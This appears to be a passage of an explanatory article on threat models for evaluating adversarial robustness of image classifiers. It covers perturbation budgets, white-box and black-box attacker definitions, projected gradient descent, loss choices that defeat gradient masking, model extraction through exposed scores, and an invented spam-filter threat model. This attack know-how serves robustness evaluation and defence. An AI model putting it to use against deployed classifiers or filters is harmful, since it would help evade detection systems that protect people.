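# Threat models in adversarial machine learning evaluation: white-box attacks, black-box attacks and natural distribution shift

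## Why a test against an attacker differs from a test on new data

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on machine learning systems and defences against them. Much of the research in this field measures how accurate a model remains when someone chooses its inputs to make it fail. Related research measures how accurate a model remains when its inputs change for ordinary reasons, such as a new camera or a new hospital. Researchers call both properties "robustness" and report both as a percentage of correct answers. These percentages are hard to compare because an attack searches for inputs that cause errors, while a test on new data uses a sample of inputs.

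### Basic terms

Most of the evidence comes from image classifiers, which assign each image one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "truck". Developers fit a classifier to training data and then report its test accuracy, the share of correct labels on examples kept out of training. Two common datasets in this field are CIFAR-10, which has small colour images (32 by 32 pixels) in ten classes, and ImageNet, which has larger photographs in a thousand classes.

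An adversarial example is an input that an attacker chooses to make a model err. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the definition that most work on defences uses. An altered input $x'$ is an adversarial example if the model misclassifies it and its distance from a natural input $x$ is at most a small number $\epsilon$, called the perturbation budget. For images, the distance is often the largest change to any single colour value, so a budget of 8/255 lets the attacker change every value by up to 8 on the usual scale from 0 to 255. The definition assumes that changes this small don't alter the true label. Some papers also require that the model classify $x$ correctly, while others count any change of label.

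An attacker can succeed with a very small perturbation budget. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) changed the label that GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier, gave a photograph by altering pixel values by about the smallest step in an 8-bit image.

A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it later runs on. Natural shift comes from how people collected unmodified data, for instance when the new photographs come from another country. Researchers also create synthetic shifts by adding noise or blur to existing test images. An attacker picks changes to exploit a particular model's weaknesses, whereas no one picks natural or synthetic shifts that way.

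A defence is a change to a model, its training or its input processing, intended to reduce errors under attack. The most widely studied defence is adversarial training, in which developers generate adversarial examples during training and fit the model to label them correctly.

### Three expected losses

A loss function $\ell$ assigns each prediction a number that is larger when the prediction is worse. Each of the three kinds of test corresponds to a different average of that number.

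| Quantity | Formula |
|---|---|
| Expected loss on the original distribution | $\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\,[\,\ell(f(x),y)\,]$ |
| Expected loss on one shifted distribution | $\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D'}\,[\,\ell(f(x),y)\,]$ |
| Expected worst-case loss within the budget | $\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\,\left[\,\max_{x':\,d(x,x')\le\epsilon}\ell(f(x'),y)\,\right]$ |

Here $f$ is the classifier, $x$ an input and $y$ its correct label. $D$ is the distribution the original data come from, and $D'$ is a different one. $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over examples drawn from the distribution written beneath it. In the last row, $d(x,x')$ is the distance between the original and the altered input, and the maximum is over every altered input within the budget $\epsilon$. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, call the quantity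 in that row the adversarial risk. Computing it would mean finding the permitted change that causes the highest loss on each example, then averaging those losses over many examples.

With the simplest loss, 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, all three quantities become error rates. Because of the maximum, an example counts as a failure if any permitted change causes an error, however rare such changes are (*Probabilistically Robust Learning*, 2022). Robust accuracy is one minus this worst-case error rate, and it can be far lower than ordinary test accuracy (clean accuracy). In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) report a standard CIFAR-10 network with a clean accuracy of 94.78% and a robust accuracy of 0% at a budget of 8/255.

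The worst-case loss can never be lower than the loss on the original distribution, because the attacker can leave the input unchanged. The loss on shifted data, however, may be higher or lower than the worst-case loss. If a shift only moved each original input by at most $\epsilon$, the worst-case loss would be an upper bound on the loss on shifted data. But a photograph of a different cat in a different room is not a small change to an old photograph, so the bound does not apply.

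### Sampling and searching

To estimate the expected loss on the original distribution, an evaluator draws examples and averages. For a classifier with 90% accuracy, the standard error is about 0.9 percentage points with 1,000 independent test examples and 0.3 with 10,000. The error can go either way, and it shrinks at a known rate. The same procedure works for shifted data, provided that the examples really come from $D'$, and the answer then holds for that one shift. (Comparing shifted accuracy between models takes more care, as a later section explains.)

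Sampling can estimate the average in the worst-case loss, but the maximum inside that average has to be found separately for each example. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, and a budget of 8/255 allows up to 17 settings for each, so each original has up to about $10^{3780}$ altered versions. That is too many to try, so evaluators run an attack, an algorithm that looks for a damaging change, commonly by following the gradient (the list of rates at which the loss rises as each input value changes).

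A successful attack produces an adversarial example that anyone can check, but a failed attack does not show that no such example exists within the budget, because the search may have been too weak to find one. The robust accuracy that a paper reports is therefore an upper bound on the true figure, as Salvatore and colleagues note. A larger test set does not solve this problem, because it only gives a more precise estimate of how often one particular attack fails.

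Uesato and colleagues showed how large the gap can be by re-testing published defences, with the models unchanged, using stronger attacks under the same budgets. One ImageNet defence uses a trained network to clean up each image before classification. At a budget of 2/255, its accuracy was 75% under the kind of attack used in its original evaluation and 0% under the stronger attack. The accuracy of PixelDefend, a defence for CIFAR-10, fell from 75% to below 10%.

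Smaller gaps remain even between strong attacks. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) reports the accuracy of several defended ImageNet classifiers under two attacks, both at a budget of 4/255. One attack takes 100 gradient steps, and the other, AutoAttack, combines four methods. One classifier, a Wide ResNet, scores 48.4% under the gradient steps and 42.4% under AutoAttack. Both attacks ran on the same 1,000 images, so the six-point difference comes from the search rather than the choice of images.

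Mathematical proof can give a lower bound on true robust accuracy by showing that no adversarial example exists within the budget around given inputs. In 2019, Carlini and colleagues preferred proofs where they were available, but noted that the computation was often intractable even for networks of modest size and that a proof about one set of inputs does not extend to any other input.

### A linear example

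Random testing might look like a cheap substitute for the search. A linear model, of the kind Goodfellow and colleagues used to explain adversarial examples, shows why it is a poor one. Suppose that a classifier has 10,000 input features and computes the score

$$s(x) = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_{10000}x_{10000},$$

where every weight $w_i$ is either $+1$ or $-1$. A positive score gives one label and a negative score the other. The attacker may change each feature by at most $\epsilon$.

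An attacker who wants to lower the score subtracts $\epsilon$ from each feature with weight $+1$ and adds $\epsilon$ to each feature with weight $-1$. Each of these changes lowers the score by $\epsilon$, so together they lower it by $10{,}000\,\epsilon$. No permitted change lowers it further, because changing one feature can't move the score by more than $\epsilon$.

If a coin toss decides the sign of each change instead, each contribution is $+\epsilon$ or $-\epsilon$ with equal probability, and most of them cancel. Their sum has mean zero and variance $10{,}000\,\epsilon^2$, so its standard deviation is $100\,\epsilon$. Random signs typically move the score by about this much, a hundredth of the worst case, although each feature changes by the same amount as before. With $n$ features, the worst case is $n\epsilon$ and the typical random change is about $\sqrt{n}\,\epsilon$, so the gap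 widens as $n$ grows.

Suppose also that some input has a score of $600\,\epsilon$. Random signs flip its label only if they shift the score by at least six standard deviations in the right direction, which happens about once in a billion tries. An attacker who knows the weights can flip the label by changing each feature by slightly more than $0.06\,\epsilon$, about a sixteenth of the budget.

Carlini and colleagues use a failure rate of this size to argue for worst-case testing in general. If a system fails once in a billion random cases, a million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of catching a failure, since $1-(1-10^{-9})^{1{,}000{,}000}\approx 0.0009995$. A 50% chance would take roughly 690 million tests. An evaluator can hardly tell this system from one that never fails by random testing, whereas a directed search may tell them apart immediately. This gives developers a reason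 to test against an attacker even where they expect none. If a determined adversary cannot make the system misbehave, random inputs are unlikely to either, though this inference depends on how well the adversary searched.

### What carries over to real networks

The factor of exactly 100 is specific to this example. Real networks have weights of different sizes, and they are not linear, so the effect of changing one feature depends on the values of the others. Even among linear models, the factor depends on how the weights are spread. In *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise*, Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018) studied the ratio between the size of the random noise needed to cause an error and the size of the worst-case change needed. They proved that when the change to each feature is limited, this ratio is, up to a constant, the sum of the absolute weights divided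 by the square root of the sum of their squares. For the model above, that is 10,000 divided by 100, or 100. For a model that uses only one feature, it is 1, so random noise of a given size is nearly as dangerous as an attack.

The cancellation does carry over wherever the decision boundary, the surface on which the label changes, is nearly flat close to the input. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved that to change the label, random noise must then be larger than the worst-case change by a factor of about the square root of the number of input values, measured by straight-line distance. For ImageNet networks the factor is around 400. In their analysis, an attacker who can search only within a randomly chosen 1% of the dimensions needs a change just 10 times the worst-case size. In tests on four networks, with search spaces down to that 1%, the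 average measured ratio was within about 10% of the prediction.

Experiments on handwritten digits show the same thing. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a linear classifier to tell 3s from 7s. Its error rate was 1.6% on clean images and 99% under the worst-case change of up to a quarter of the pixel range. A non-linear network trained on all ten digits misclassified 89.4% of adversarial examples made with the same limit. Training that kind of network on images with random noise of the same size hardly helped. It still misclassified 86.2% of adversarial examples after training with one type of noise and 90.4% with another. Training on adversarial examples reduced the error rate to 17.9%, but this was measured against a one-step attack that later work regards as weak.

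Good results under noise are therefore weak evidence of robustness to attack, unless the error rate is extremely low. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) calculates how low it must be for ImageNet, assuming a locally flat boundary. For the nearest error to be more than 5.0 units away, the error rate under heavy random noise, with a standard deviation of 0.6, would have to be below $10^{-15}$, which is too low for any test set to confirm.

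Researchers do not yet know why errors lie so close to ordinary inputs in real networks. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples*, trained 192 networks on copies of the same images at different resolutions and found that attacks generally needed smaller changes as resolution rose. For one undefended model, the average squared change per pixel fell tenfold between 64 by 64 and 400 by 400 pixels. This trend fits the linear example, but they could not separate the effect of the data's geometry from that of the network's architecture. Salvatore and colleagues favour a geometric explanation. The images that a standard CIFAR-10 network confidently assigns to one class spread over about 3,060 of the 3,072 available dimensions, compared with roughly 10 to 20 for natural images of that class,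 so every image lies near some region with the wrong label. Across 18 networks, those with higher robust accuracy tended to spread these images over fewer dimensions, but this correlation does not prove the cause. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) also points out that a general geometric argument that adversarial examples are everywhere does not explain why a single gradient step so often finds one.

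### Baselines for attacks and for defences

A baseline is the simplest credible alternative to compare a new result with. The word has different uses for attacks and defences because a failed search is ambiguous.

A baseline helps detect when a new attack's search does not work. Carlini and colleagues advise trying the attack on models that researchers have already broken, or on models built to be weak. If it fails there, the attack is at fault. Another check is to compare it with random search within the same budget. A gradient-based attack should find far more adversarial examples than random search does, and if random search finds some that the attack missed, the attack needs to be fixed.

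A new defence should be compared with the undefended model, both on clean inputs and under attack. It should also be compared with earlier defences, using the accuracy they retain under the strongest known attacks. If a defence claimed 99% accuracy and later work cut that to 80%, Carlini and colleagues insist that the comparison use 80%.

Papers often leave out the undefended model. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares 186 adversarially trained models with ordinary ones. The most robust CIFAR-10 model at a budget of 8/255 has an accuracy of 93.6% on clean images and 75.28% under AutoAttack, so the attack succeeds on about a fifth of the images that the model first labelled correctly. Its clean accuracy is 5.9 points below the best ordinary classifier's 99.5%, but its gain in robustness is large, since the standard network in the study by Salvatore and colleagues has 0% accuracy under attack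 at the same budget. On average, the clean accuracy of the 98 defended models in this category is 12.0 points below that of the best ordinary classifier, but only 7.6 points below that of ordinary models with the same or a similar architecture. The comparison by architecture comes closer to isolating the effect of the defence, although Bunzel approximated about half of the matches across the whole benchmark.

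All these comparisons are valid only if both results are for the same attacker. An accuracy of 75.28% at a budget of 8/255 guarantees nothing about accuracy at twice that budget, or against an attacker who rotates the image. Comparing the figure with another therefore requires a threat model, which is a statement of the attacker's goal, knowledge and capabilities.

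## What a threat model has to state

Carlini and colleagues argue that without a threat model, a defence is often either trivially falsifiable or not falsifiable at all. Suppose a paper claims only that its defence makes an image classifier robust. If nothing limits the attacker, anyone can refute the claim, for instance by swapping a photograph of a cat for one of a dog and seeing the label change, or by corrupting the stored model. If the developers can choose the limits after seeing the attack, no experiment can contradict them. When a critic alters a cat photograph so that it still looks like a cat but fools the model, the developers can answer that the change was larger than any they had in mind. The argument holds even for research that has nothing to do with security.

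A stated threat model also limits which attacks count as breaking the defence. Suppose developers claim robustness to changes with a Euclidean length of at most 1.5, and an attack succeeds by changing each pixel value by up to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. On a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, such a change can have a length of $0.1\sqrt{3072}\approx 5.5$, which is more than the claimed limit. Carlini and colleagues would call this attack useful research, but they would not count it as a break of the defence.

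### Goal

An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong label, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the model gives the wrong label the attacker chose. On ImageNet, any of 999 wrong labels counts as a success for an untargeted attack. Every targeted success is also an untargeted success, but a model that rarely gives the attacker's chosen label may still often give other wrong labels.

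A threat model must also specify which errors matter. A malware detector's developers may care only about malicious files that pass as harmless. Suppose attackers can disguise 40% of malicious files but can't make any harmless file look malicious. On a test set with equal numbers of malicious and harmless files, the attack success rate over all files is 20%, half the rate the developers care about.

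A threat model also has to define a wrong answer. *SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023), a survey of black-box attacks on image classifiers, counts the model's answer for an altered image as wrong if it differs from the true label of the original image. Other researchers compare the answer with the model's answer for the original image, or with the true label of the altered image. The three definitions agree if the model classified the original correctly and the alteration didn't change the true label.

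### Capabilities

The right distance measure for a perturbation budget depends on the data. Limiting the change to each value suits images, whereas for yes-or-no features it makes more sense to limit how many the attacker may flip. For malware, the change may not need to be small, because the attacker can add as much unused code as they like, provided that the program still does its damage and escapes detection. An evaluator therefore has to check that the altered program still works.

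Many evaluations implicitly assume that the attacker can set the model's input values directly. This is reasonable for image files, but someone trying to fool a face recognition camera has to wear the adversarial pattern, and the camera angle and lighting change how it appears. Other systems first compute features from raw data, and those features constrain one another. If an attack lowers a network connection's recorded average packet size but leaves the packet count and total bytes unchanged, the altered record describes traffic that can't exist. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), reports that attacks designed for images have this problem when applied to network data.

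The attacker may also be able to interfere before the model is in use. Vassilev and colleagues list capabilities that include controlling training data, model parameters, source code and test inputs, and sending queries. Testing a defence only on altered test inputs provides no evidence that it works against poisoned training data, so its threat model should explicitly exclude poisoning.

### Knowledge and Kerckhoffs' principle

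Security researchers follow a rule, named after the nineteenth-century cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs, that a system should stay secure even if the attacker knows how it works. Designs leak and are expensive to replace, so cryptographers publish their algorithms and keep only a short key secret.

Carlini and colleagues apply the principle to every defence, including those whose developers assume that the attacker can't see the model's parameters. They see no reason to study an attacker who is unaware of the defence, since stopping such an attacker is a bare minimum. Some papers still include that ignorance in their definitions. *Divided We Fall* (2025), for example, defines a black-box attacker as one who knows neither the model nor whether any defence is present.

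The principle still permits a small secret if it meets two conditions given by Carlini and colleagues. The defender must be able to replace the secret easily if it leaks, and an attacker must not be able to extract any information about it by querying the system.

A defence might add the same secret vector $v$ to the model's output scores $z(x)$ for every input. An attacker who knows the model can recover $v$ with one query, by computing $z(x)$ and subtracting it from the system's output, $z(x)+v$. The defence passes the replacement test because the defender can easily pick a new vector, but the attacker can find the new vector with one more query.

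Now suppose the system draws a fresh random vector $r$ for each query. The attacker can recover the $r$ used for one answer by subtraction, but can't use it to predict the next draw. Keeping the draws secret is acceptable, provided that the threat model lets the attacker know their distribution. The attacker can then plan for the noise, for example by looking for a change that works for most draws.

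In most of this literature, an attack is adaptive if it is designed around a particular defence. Duddu, He and colleagues (2026) object to that usage in *SoK*, a survey of attackers who cooperate. They assume by default that every attacker knows the defence, and call an attacker "adaptive" only if it also adjusts later queries in response to earlier answers. A paper that reports an adaptive attack should therefore state which meaning it uses.

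### White-box, grey-box and black-box

Most papers summarise the attacker's knowledge with one of these labels, but they define the labels differently. The table compares the NIST taxonomy and the survey by Duddu and colleagues with two studies of specific attacks. *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification* (2025) covers attacks on models that recognise a radio transmitter by quirks in its signal. *The Eminence in Shadow* (2025) covers backdoors, which an attacker plants by poisoning training data.

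| Source | White-box attacker knows | Grey-box attacker knows | Black-box attacker has |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vassilev and colleagues | The whole system, including training data, architecture and hyperparameters | Anything in between, such as the parameters but not the training data | Little or no knowledge, and perhaps queries |
| Duddu and colleagues | Architecture, parameters and training process | Architecture and training configuration, but not parameters | Answers to queries |
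| *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification* | Model and dataset | In one setting, the model but not the dataset | A surrogate model and surrogate data |
| *The Eminence in Shadow* | Architecture and data distribution | Data domain, task and rough model family | Public surrogates and synthetic data |

If a developer releases a model's parameters but not its training data, an attacker who downloads the model can compute every gradient. Carlini and colleagues would therefore call the attack white-box. It is grey-box under NIST's general definition, but the same document's section on adversarial examples describes the white-box attacker as knowing the architecture and parameters, and does not mention training data. In the backdoor study, a white-box attacker need not know any parameters, because the attacker acts before training has produced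 them.

"Black-box" is just as ambiguous, because it covers both attackers who send thousands of queries and attackers who send none. NIST's taxonomy divides query attacks into score-based ones, which use the model's confidence scores, and decision-based ones, which use only its final labels. It puts attacks that transfer from another model in a separate category.

Agreeing on definitions would not fully solve the problem, because attackers can't all be ranked on a single scale of knowledge. Fenaux and Kerschbaum (2024), in *SoK*, divide an attacker's information into four categories: the model, the data, the training process and the defence. They rank one piece of information above another if an attacker could efficiently compute the second from the first. Parameters rank above confidence scores, since anyone with the parameters can run the model, and scores rank above labels, since the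 label is the class with the highest score. But an attacker can't compute the training set from a few labels, or the target's exact labels from the training set, so neither ranks above the other. Fenaux and Kerschbaum conclude from their survey of published attacks that knowing the training data or process can make up for much of what an attacker does not know about the model.

### Queries, feedback and data

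Suya and colleagues replace the single label "black-box" with four questions. They sorted 164 published attacks by the answers.

- **Can the attacker query the target before the final attempt?** A malware author may have no access to the victim's detector. At the other extreme, an attacker may hold the model on their own hardware in an encrypted enclave, where they can query it without limit but can't read its parameters.
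- **What does each answer contain?** It may be only the predicted label, the confidence scores of the top few classes, or the scores of all classes.
- **How closely does the attacker's data match the target's training data?** The inputs and labels may come from the same distribution, from one that partly overlaps with it, or from an unrelated one.
- **Is there enough of that data to train a useful model?** The survey sets no fixed threshold, because the amount depends on the task.

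Attackers who can't query get no answers, so the first two questions give four settings. With three levels of data quality and two of quantity, there are 24 combinations. The survey found no attacks in 12 of them. Eight of those 12 involve attackers who have plenty of data, but whose data matches the target's data only partly or not at all. Suya and colleagues consider this perhaps the most relevant case in practice, because anyone can collect loosely similar images from the internet. They also found only one attack designed for answers that contain just the top few scores, although commercial services often return such answers.

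Publicly available pretrained models make it harder to specify what data an attacker has. An attacker with no data of their own may download a model trained on data much like the target's, and so benefit from that data indirectly. Suya and colleagues classify such an attacker as having too little data, but of the same quality as the downloaded model's training set.

Their scheme puts an attacker with ten queries in the same category as one with a million, whereas Duddu and colleagues record whether the attacker gets one query, a fixed number or an unlimited number. Papers also define overlap differently. For Duddu and colleagues, "no overlap" means that the attacker's examples are not in the training data but come from the same distribution. Suya and colleagues would call that complete overlap, because they compare distributions rather than individual examples. Describing the attacker's data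 in plain words is the safest way to avoid this confusion.

### What the interface discloses

A service that hides its model can still reveal much about it through what it returns. *SoK* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2026) reviews 25 studies of attacks that use explanations, the extra information that some services return to show why a model made a prediction. The survey records what the attacker knows about the model separately from what the deployed system returns. A service that returns only labels and one that returns gradients both count as black-box if their parameters are hidden. The attacks in the survey steal models or private data, but the same distinction applies to attacks that cause misclassification.

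For the linear classifier from the previous section, the gradient of the score is the list of its 10,000 weights, each $+1$ or $-1$. A service that returned this gradient would reveal every weight in one answer. If it returned only one of two labels, each answer would carry at most one bit, so an attacker would need at least 10,000 answers to be sure of every weight. The difference can also be large for real networks. In one experiment that Oksuz and colleagues describe, attackers trained a 95% accurate copy of a handwritten-digit classifier with 10 gradient queries, while doing so with labels took 1,000 queries.

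Systems sometimes disclose information outside their official interface. Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020) addresses a reported weakness in the company's spam filter, which wrote scores into e-mail headers. Outsiders could collect these scores to train a copy of the hidden model and learn how to write messages that scored well. Proofpoint rated the problem as low in severity. It said that it updated its spam rules every five minutes. These frequent updates made the hidden model easier to replace. Proofpoint added that the modelled score was only an intermediate value and that most customers also used a second engine that adapted to each recipient. It told customers they could remove the header without making the product less effective.

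### Operating conditions when there is no attacker

A test on naturally shifted data has no attacker, but evaluators still need to state its limits. In *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of models that predict the results of actions, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ask evaluators to describe operating conditions "without inventing an attacker". These conditions include the training and test distributions, how much the environment varies, the sensors and the model version.

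Engineers of self-driving cars already write such descriptions. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) explains that an operational design domain sets the conditions in which a system must work, such as places, times of day and types of road. A test on dry motorways in daylight provides no evidence about driving in snow at night. For this reason, *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) treats the domain as part of the claim rather than a qualification added afterwards.

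A useful description of a distribution shift first states who collected the data, where and when they collected it, and how they chose the examples. It then says what changed between training and testing. In covariate shift, the inputs change but the correct label for any given input does not, as when a spam filter meets messages about a new product. In concept shift, the correct label itself changes, for example when a user comes to regard a newsletter as spam. In label shift, as *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) defines it, the share of each label changes while the inputs within each label look the same.

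Label shift alone can change a model's accuracy. Suppose a filter catches 95% of spam and lets through 99% of legitimate mail. If 40% of mail is spam, the filter's accuracy is $0.4\times 0.95+0.6\times 0.99=97.4\%$. If the share of spam rises to 80%, accuracy falls to 95.8%, although the filter handles each kind of message as well as before.

The description should also state the limits on the developers' knowledge of the new data, just as it would state the limits on an attacker's knowledge of the model in a security test. The developers may have had labelled examples from the new source, unlabelled examples or none, and they may have used the test results to choose between versions of the model. If they tuned the model on photographs from a particular hospital, its results there do not show how well it would work at a hospital that nobody anticipated.

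### How the purpose changes the statement

Carlini and colleagues give security as one of three common reasons for testing a model against an attacker. For that purpose, the threat model should describe someone who might really attack. It can limit the attacker's queries if the system enforces that limit. Whether it should assume the strongest attacker or the most likely one is disputed.

Another reason to test a model against an attacker is to find out how badly it could fail by chance. Carlini and colleagues doubt that many people have a financial motive to make self-driving cars crash, but an unlucky combination of glare and dirt could still cause a crash. Here the attacker is only a way to search for failures, so there is no reason to hide the model's parameters from it. The set of permitted changes matters much more, because it has to cover the variation the car could meet on the road.

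The third reason is to measure progress towards human abilities, since small changes that hardly trouble people can reduce a model's accuracy to the level of guessing. For this purpose, a simple perturbation budget that many research groups can share is more useful than a realistic attacker. Carlini and colleagues accept that limits on pixel changes match real threats poorly, but defend these limits because they are precise and because a model that fails under them will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions too.

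### A complete statement for a spam filter

The following statement is for an invented filter that protects business e-mail accounts. All the figures are invented too.

| Part | Statement |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Security against senders of fraudulent bulk mail |
| Goal | Get a fraudulent message into the recipient's inbox. Causing the filter to block legitimate mail does not count. |
| Capabilities | The attacker may rewrite the subject and text and add up to 200 words. The link must still work, and two human readers must agree that the message makes the same offer. The attacker can't alter the training data or use an account that the recipient trusts. |
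| Knowledge | The filter's design, training procedure and defences, but not its parameters, which change with weekly retraining |
| Queries | Up to 200 test messages for each fraudulent message, all within one week |
| Feedback | Only whether a test message reached the inbox or the spam folder. The headers contain no score. |
| Data and models | 100,000 public e-mails, some of them similar to the training data, and any public pretrained model |
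| Claim under attack | The filter catches 2,000 fraudulent messages in their original form. Attacks designed against this filter get at most 5% of them delivered. |
| Operating conditions | The developers trained the filter on mail up to December 2025. They tested it on mail that 500 accounts at other companies received in March 2026, and saw none of this mail until they had fixed the filter's settings. |
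| Claim without an attacker | The filter sends at most 1 in 1,000 legitimate messages to the spam folder. |

The limit on queries is essential to the claim because the parameters do not fully pass the extraction test. An attacker learns a little about them from each answer, and with enough answers could build a good copy of the filter. The evaluators must therefore start each of the 2,000 attempts without the answers gathered in the others.

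A critic can now refute the claim by getting more than 100 of the 2,000 messages delivered while staying within these limits. A critic who succeeds by taking over a trusted account has found a real danger to the company's customers, but has not refuted the claim.

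## Evaluation when the attacker knows everything about the model

A white-box attacker knows the model, its parameters and the defence, and can therefore compute gradients. To test a defence in this setting, an evaluator acts as the attacker and searches for adversarial examples, nearly always with an algorithm. In ordinary computer security, people still devise most new attacks, with automated tools as an aid. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) points out that, by contrast, algorithms that need little compute break defences against adversarial examples far more effectively than any person could.

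### Projected gradient descent

The most common of these algorithms is projected gradient descent (PGD). It repeatedly takes a small step that raises the model's loss, then brings the input back within the perturbation budget. When the budget limits the change to each input value, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, write the update as

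$$x_{k+1}=\mathrm{Proj}_B\big(x_k+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x_k,y))\big).$$

Here $x_k$ is the input after $k$ steps, $y$ is its correct label, $L$ is the loss the attacker wants to raise, and $\alpha$ is the step size. The sign function replaces each entry of the gradient $\nabla_x L$ with 1 if it is positive, −1 if it is negative and 0 if it is zero. $B$ is the set of all inputs within $\epsilon$ of the original, and $\mathrm{Proj}_B$ replaces any input outside $B$ with the nearest one inside it.

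An evaluator runs the attack on each test image as follows:

1. Choose a random starting point $x_0$ in $B$.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current input.
3. Add $\alpha$ to each value whose gradient entry is positive, and subtract $\alpha$ from each value whose entry is negative.
4. Move any value that is now more than $\epsilon$ from the original back to the limit, and keep all values in the valid range for pixels.
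5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, and count a success if the model gives any of these inputs a wrong label.

Suppose a pixel's original value is 100, the budget is 8 and the step size is 2. If the random start is 105 and the loss rises with the pixel value, the first step gives 107. The second would give 109, which the projection reduces to 108. If the gradient later changes sign, the value goes down to 106.

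For the linear classifier in the first section, a single step of size $\epsilon$ finds the worst case, because the gradient is the same everywhere. In a real network the gradient changes as the input moves, so an attack needs many small steps. Goodfellow and colleagues introduced the one-step version, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), to show that networks behave almost linearly. Many ineffective defences stop it, so Carlini and colleagues warn evaluators never to rely on it alone.

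### A protocol for the search

PGD is only a starting point, because a defence may stop the standard version without stopping an attacker who modifies it. The attack should therefore cover the whole defence. If a defence cleans each image before classifying it, the evaluator should compute gradients through both the cleaning step and the classifier. An evaluator who attacks only the classifier may produce changes that the cleaning step removes, even though slightly different changes would have survived.

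The loss must also suit the defence. Some defences include a detector that rejects suspicious inputs, so the attacker must get a wrong label without being rejected. An attack that only raises the classifier's loss may produce images that the detector catches every time. Tramèr and colleagues call a loss consistent if higher values always mean a stronger attack. An attack that uses an inconsistent loss can fail even if it finds the highest possible value. They attack several detectors by picking a natural image from another class and altering the original image until the network's internal representations of the two match.

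Even against an ordinary classifier, an attack can fail if its loss is badly chosen. The usual choice is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives the correct label. The model computes probabilities from the exponentials of its scores. If it gives three classes the scores 10, 0 and −5, and the first class is correct, the two wrong labels together get a probability of about 0.00005. Multiplying every score by 20 doesn't change the label the model gives any input, but it lowers the probability of the wrong labels to about $10^{-87}$. Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds this to zero, and the gradient becomes zero too. PGD then stays at its starting point, and the model looks robust.

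Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found this problem in a published CIFAR-10 defence. Almost every entry of its gradient was zero, and simply dividing the scores by a constant made PGD far more effective. They propose a different loss, the difference of logits ratio (DLR), where "logits" means the scores:

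$$\mathrm{DLR}(x,y)=-\frac{z_y-\max_{i\neq y}z_i}{z_{(1)}-z_{(3)}}.$$

The numerator is the gap between the correct class's score and the best wrong score, and the denominator is the gap between the highest and third-highest scores. In the example above, the loss is $-10/15$ before the multiplication and $-200/300$ after it, which is the same number.

A white-box attack has to run until it stops improving. Carlini and colleagues suggest doubling the number of steps and checking that the success rate does not rise. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet with a perturbation budget of 8/255, white-box attacks generally stop improving in under 100 or 1,000 steps, although some have needed a million. Carlini and colleagues also report that using at least ten random starting points works well. A paper should not limit the attacker to a small number of steps in order to claim robustness, because hardly any real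 attacker could compute 100 steps but not 1,000.

More steps do not help if the attack itself is unsuitable, so the evaluator also needs attacks that differ from one another. An attack that uses no gradients, or one that targets particular wrong labels, is a more informative addition to PGD than a version of PGD without the random start, which adds very little. At least one attack should differ from the one used in training, since an adversarially trained model can overfit to the attack that generated its training examples.

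An image counts as robust only if every attack on it fails. The table below shows invented results for five images and three attacks.

| Image | PGD with cross-entropy | PGD with another loss | Gradient-free attack | Robust to all three? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Correct label | Correct label | Correct label | Yes |
| 2 | Wrong label | Correct label | Correct label | No |
| 3 | Correct label | Wrong label | Correct label | No |
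| 4 | Correct label | Correct label | Wrong label | No |
| 5 | Wrong label | Wrong label | Correct label | No |
| Accuracy | 60% | 60% | 80% | 20% |

The average accuracy over the three attacks is 67%, but an attacker who can try all three succeeds on four images out of five, so the correct figure is 20%. Even the lowest accuracy under any single attack is three times that. Weak attacks also inflate the average. Adding a fourth attack that never succeeds would raise it to 75% and leave the correct figure at 20%.

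Carlini and colleagues say that accuracy under the strongest single attack is often very close to the worst-case accuracy, where each image faces the attack that works best against it, but they still recommend reporting the worst-case figure. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) reports it for FGSM, two versions of PGD and one other attack. All four follow gradients, so a defence that makes gradients uninformative could defeat them all. The paper reduces this risk by also reporting results under AutoAttack, which includes a gradient-free method.

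### Gradient masking

A defence masks gradients if it makes them useless to an attack without removing the adversarial examples. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, identify three ways a defence's design can cause this and give a remedy for each.

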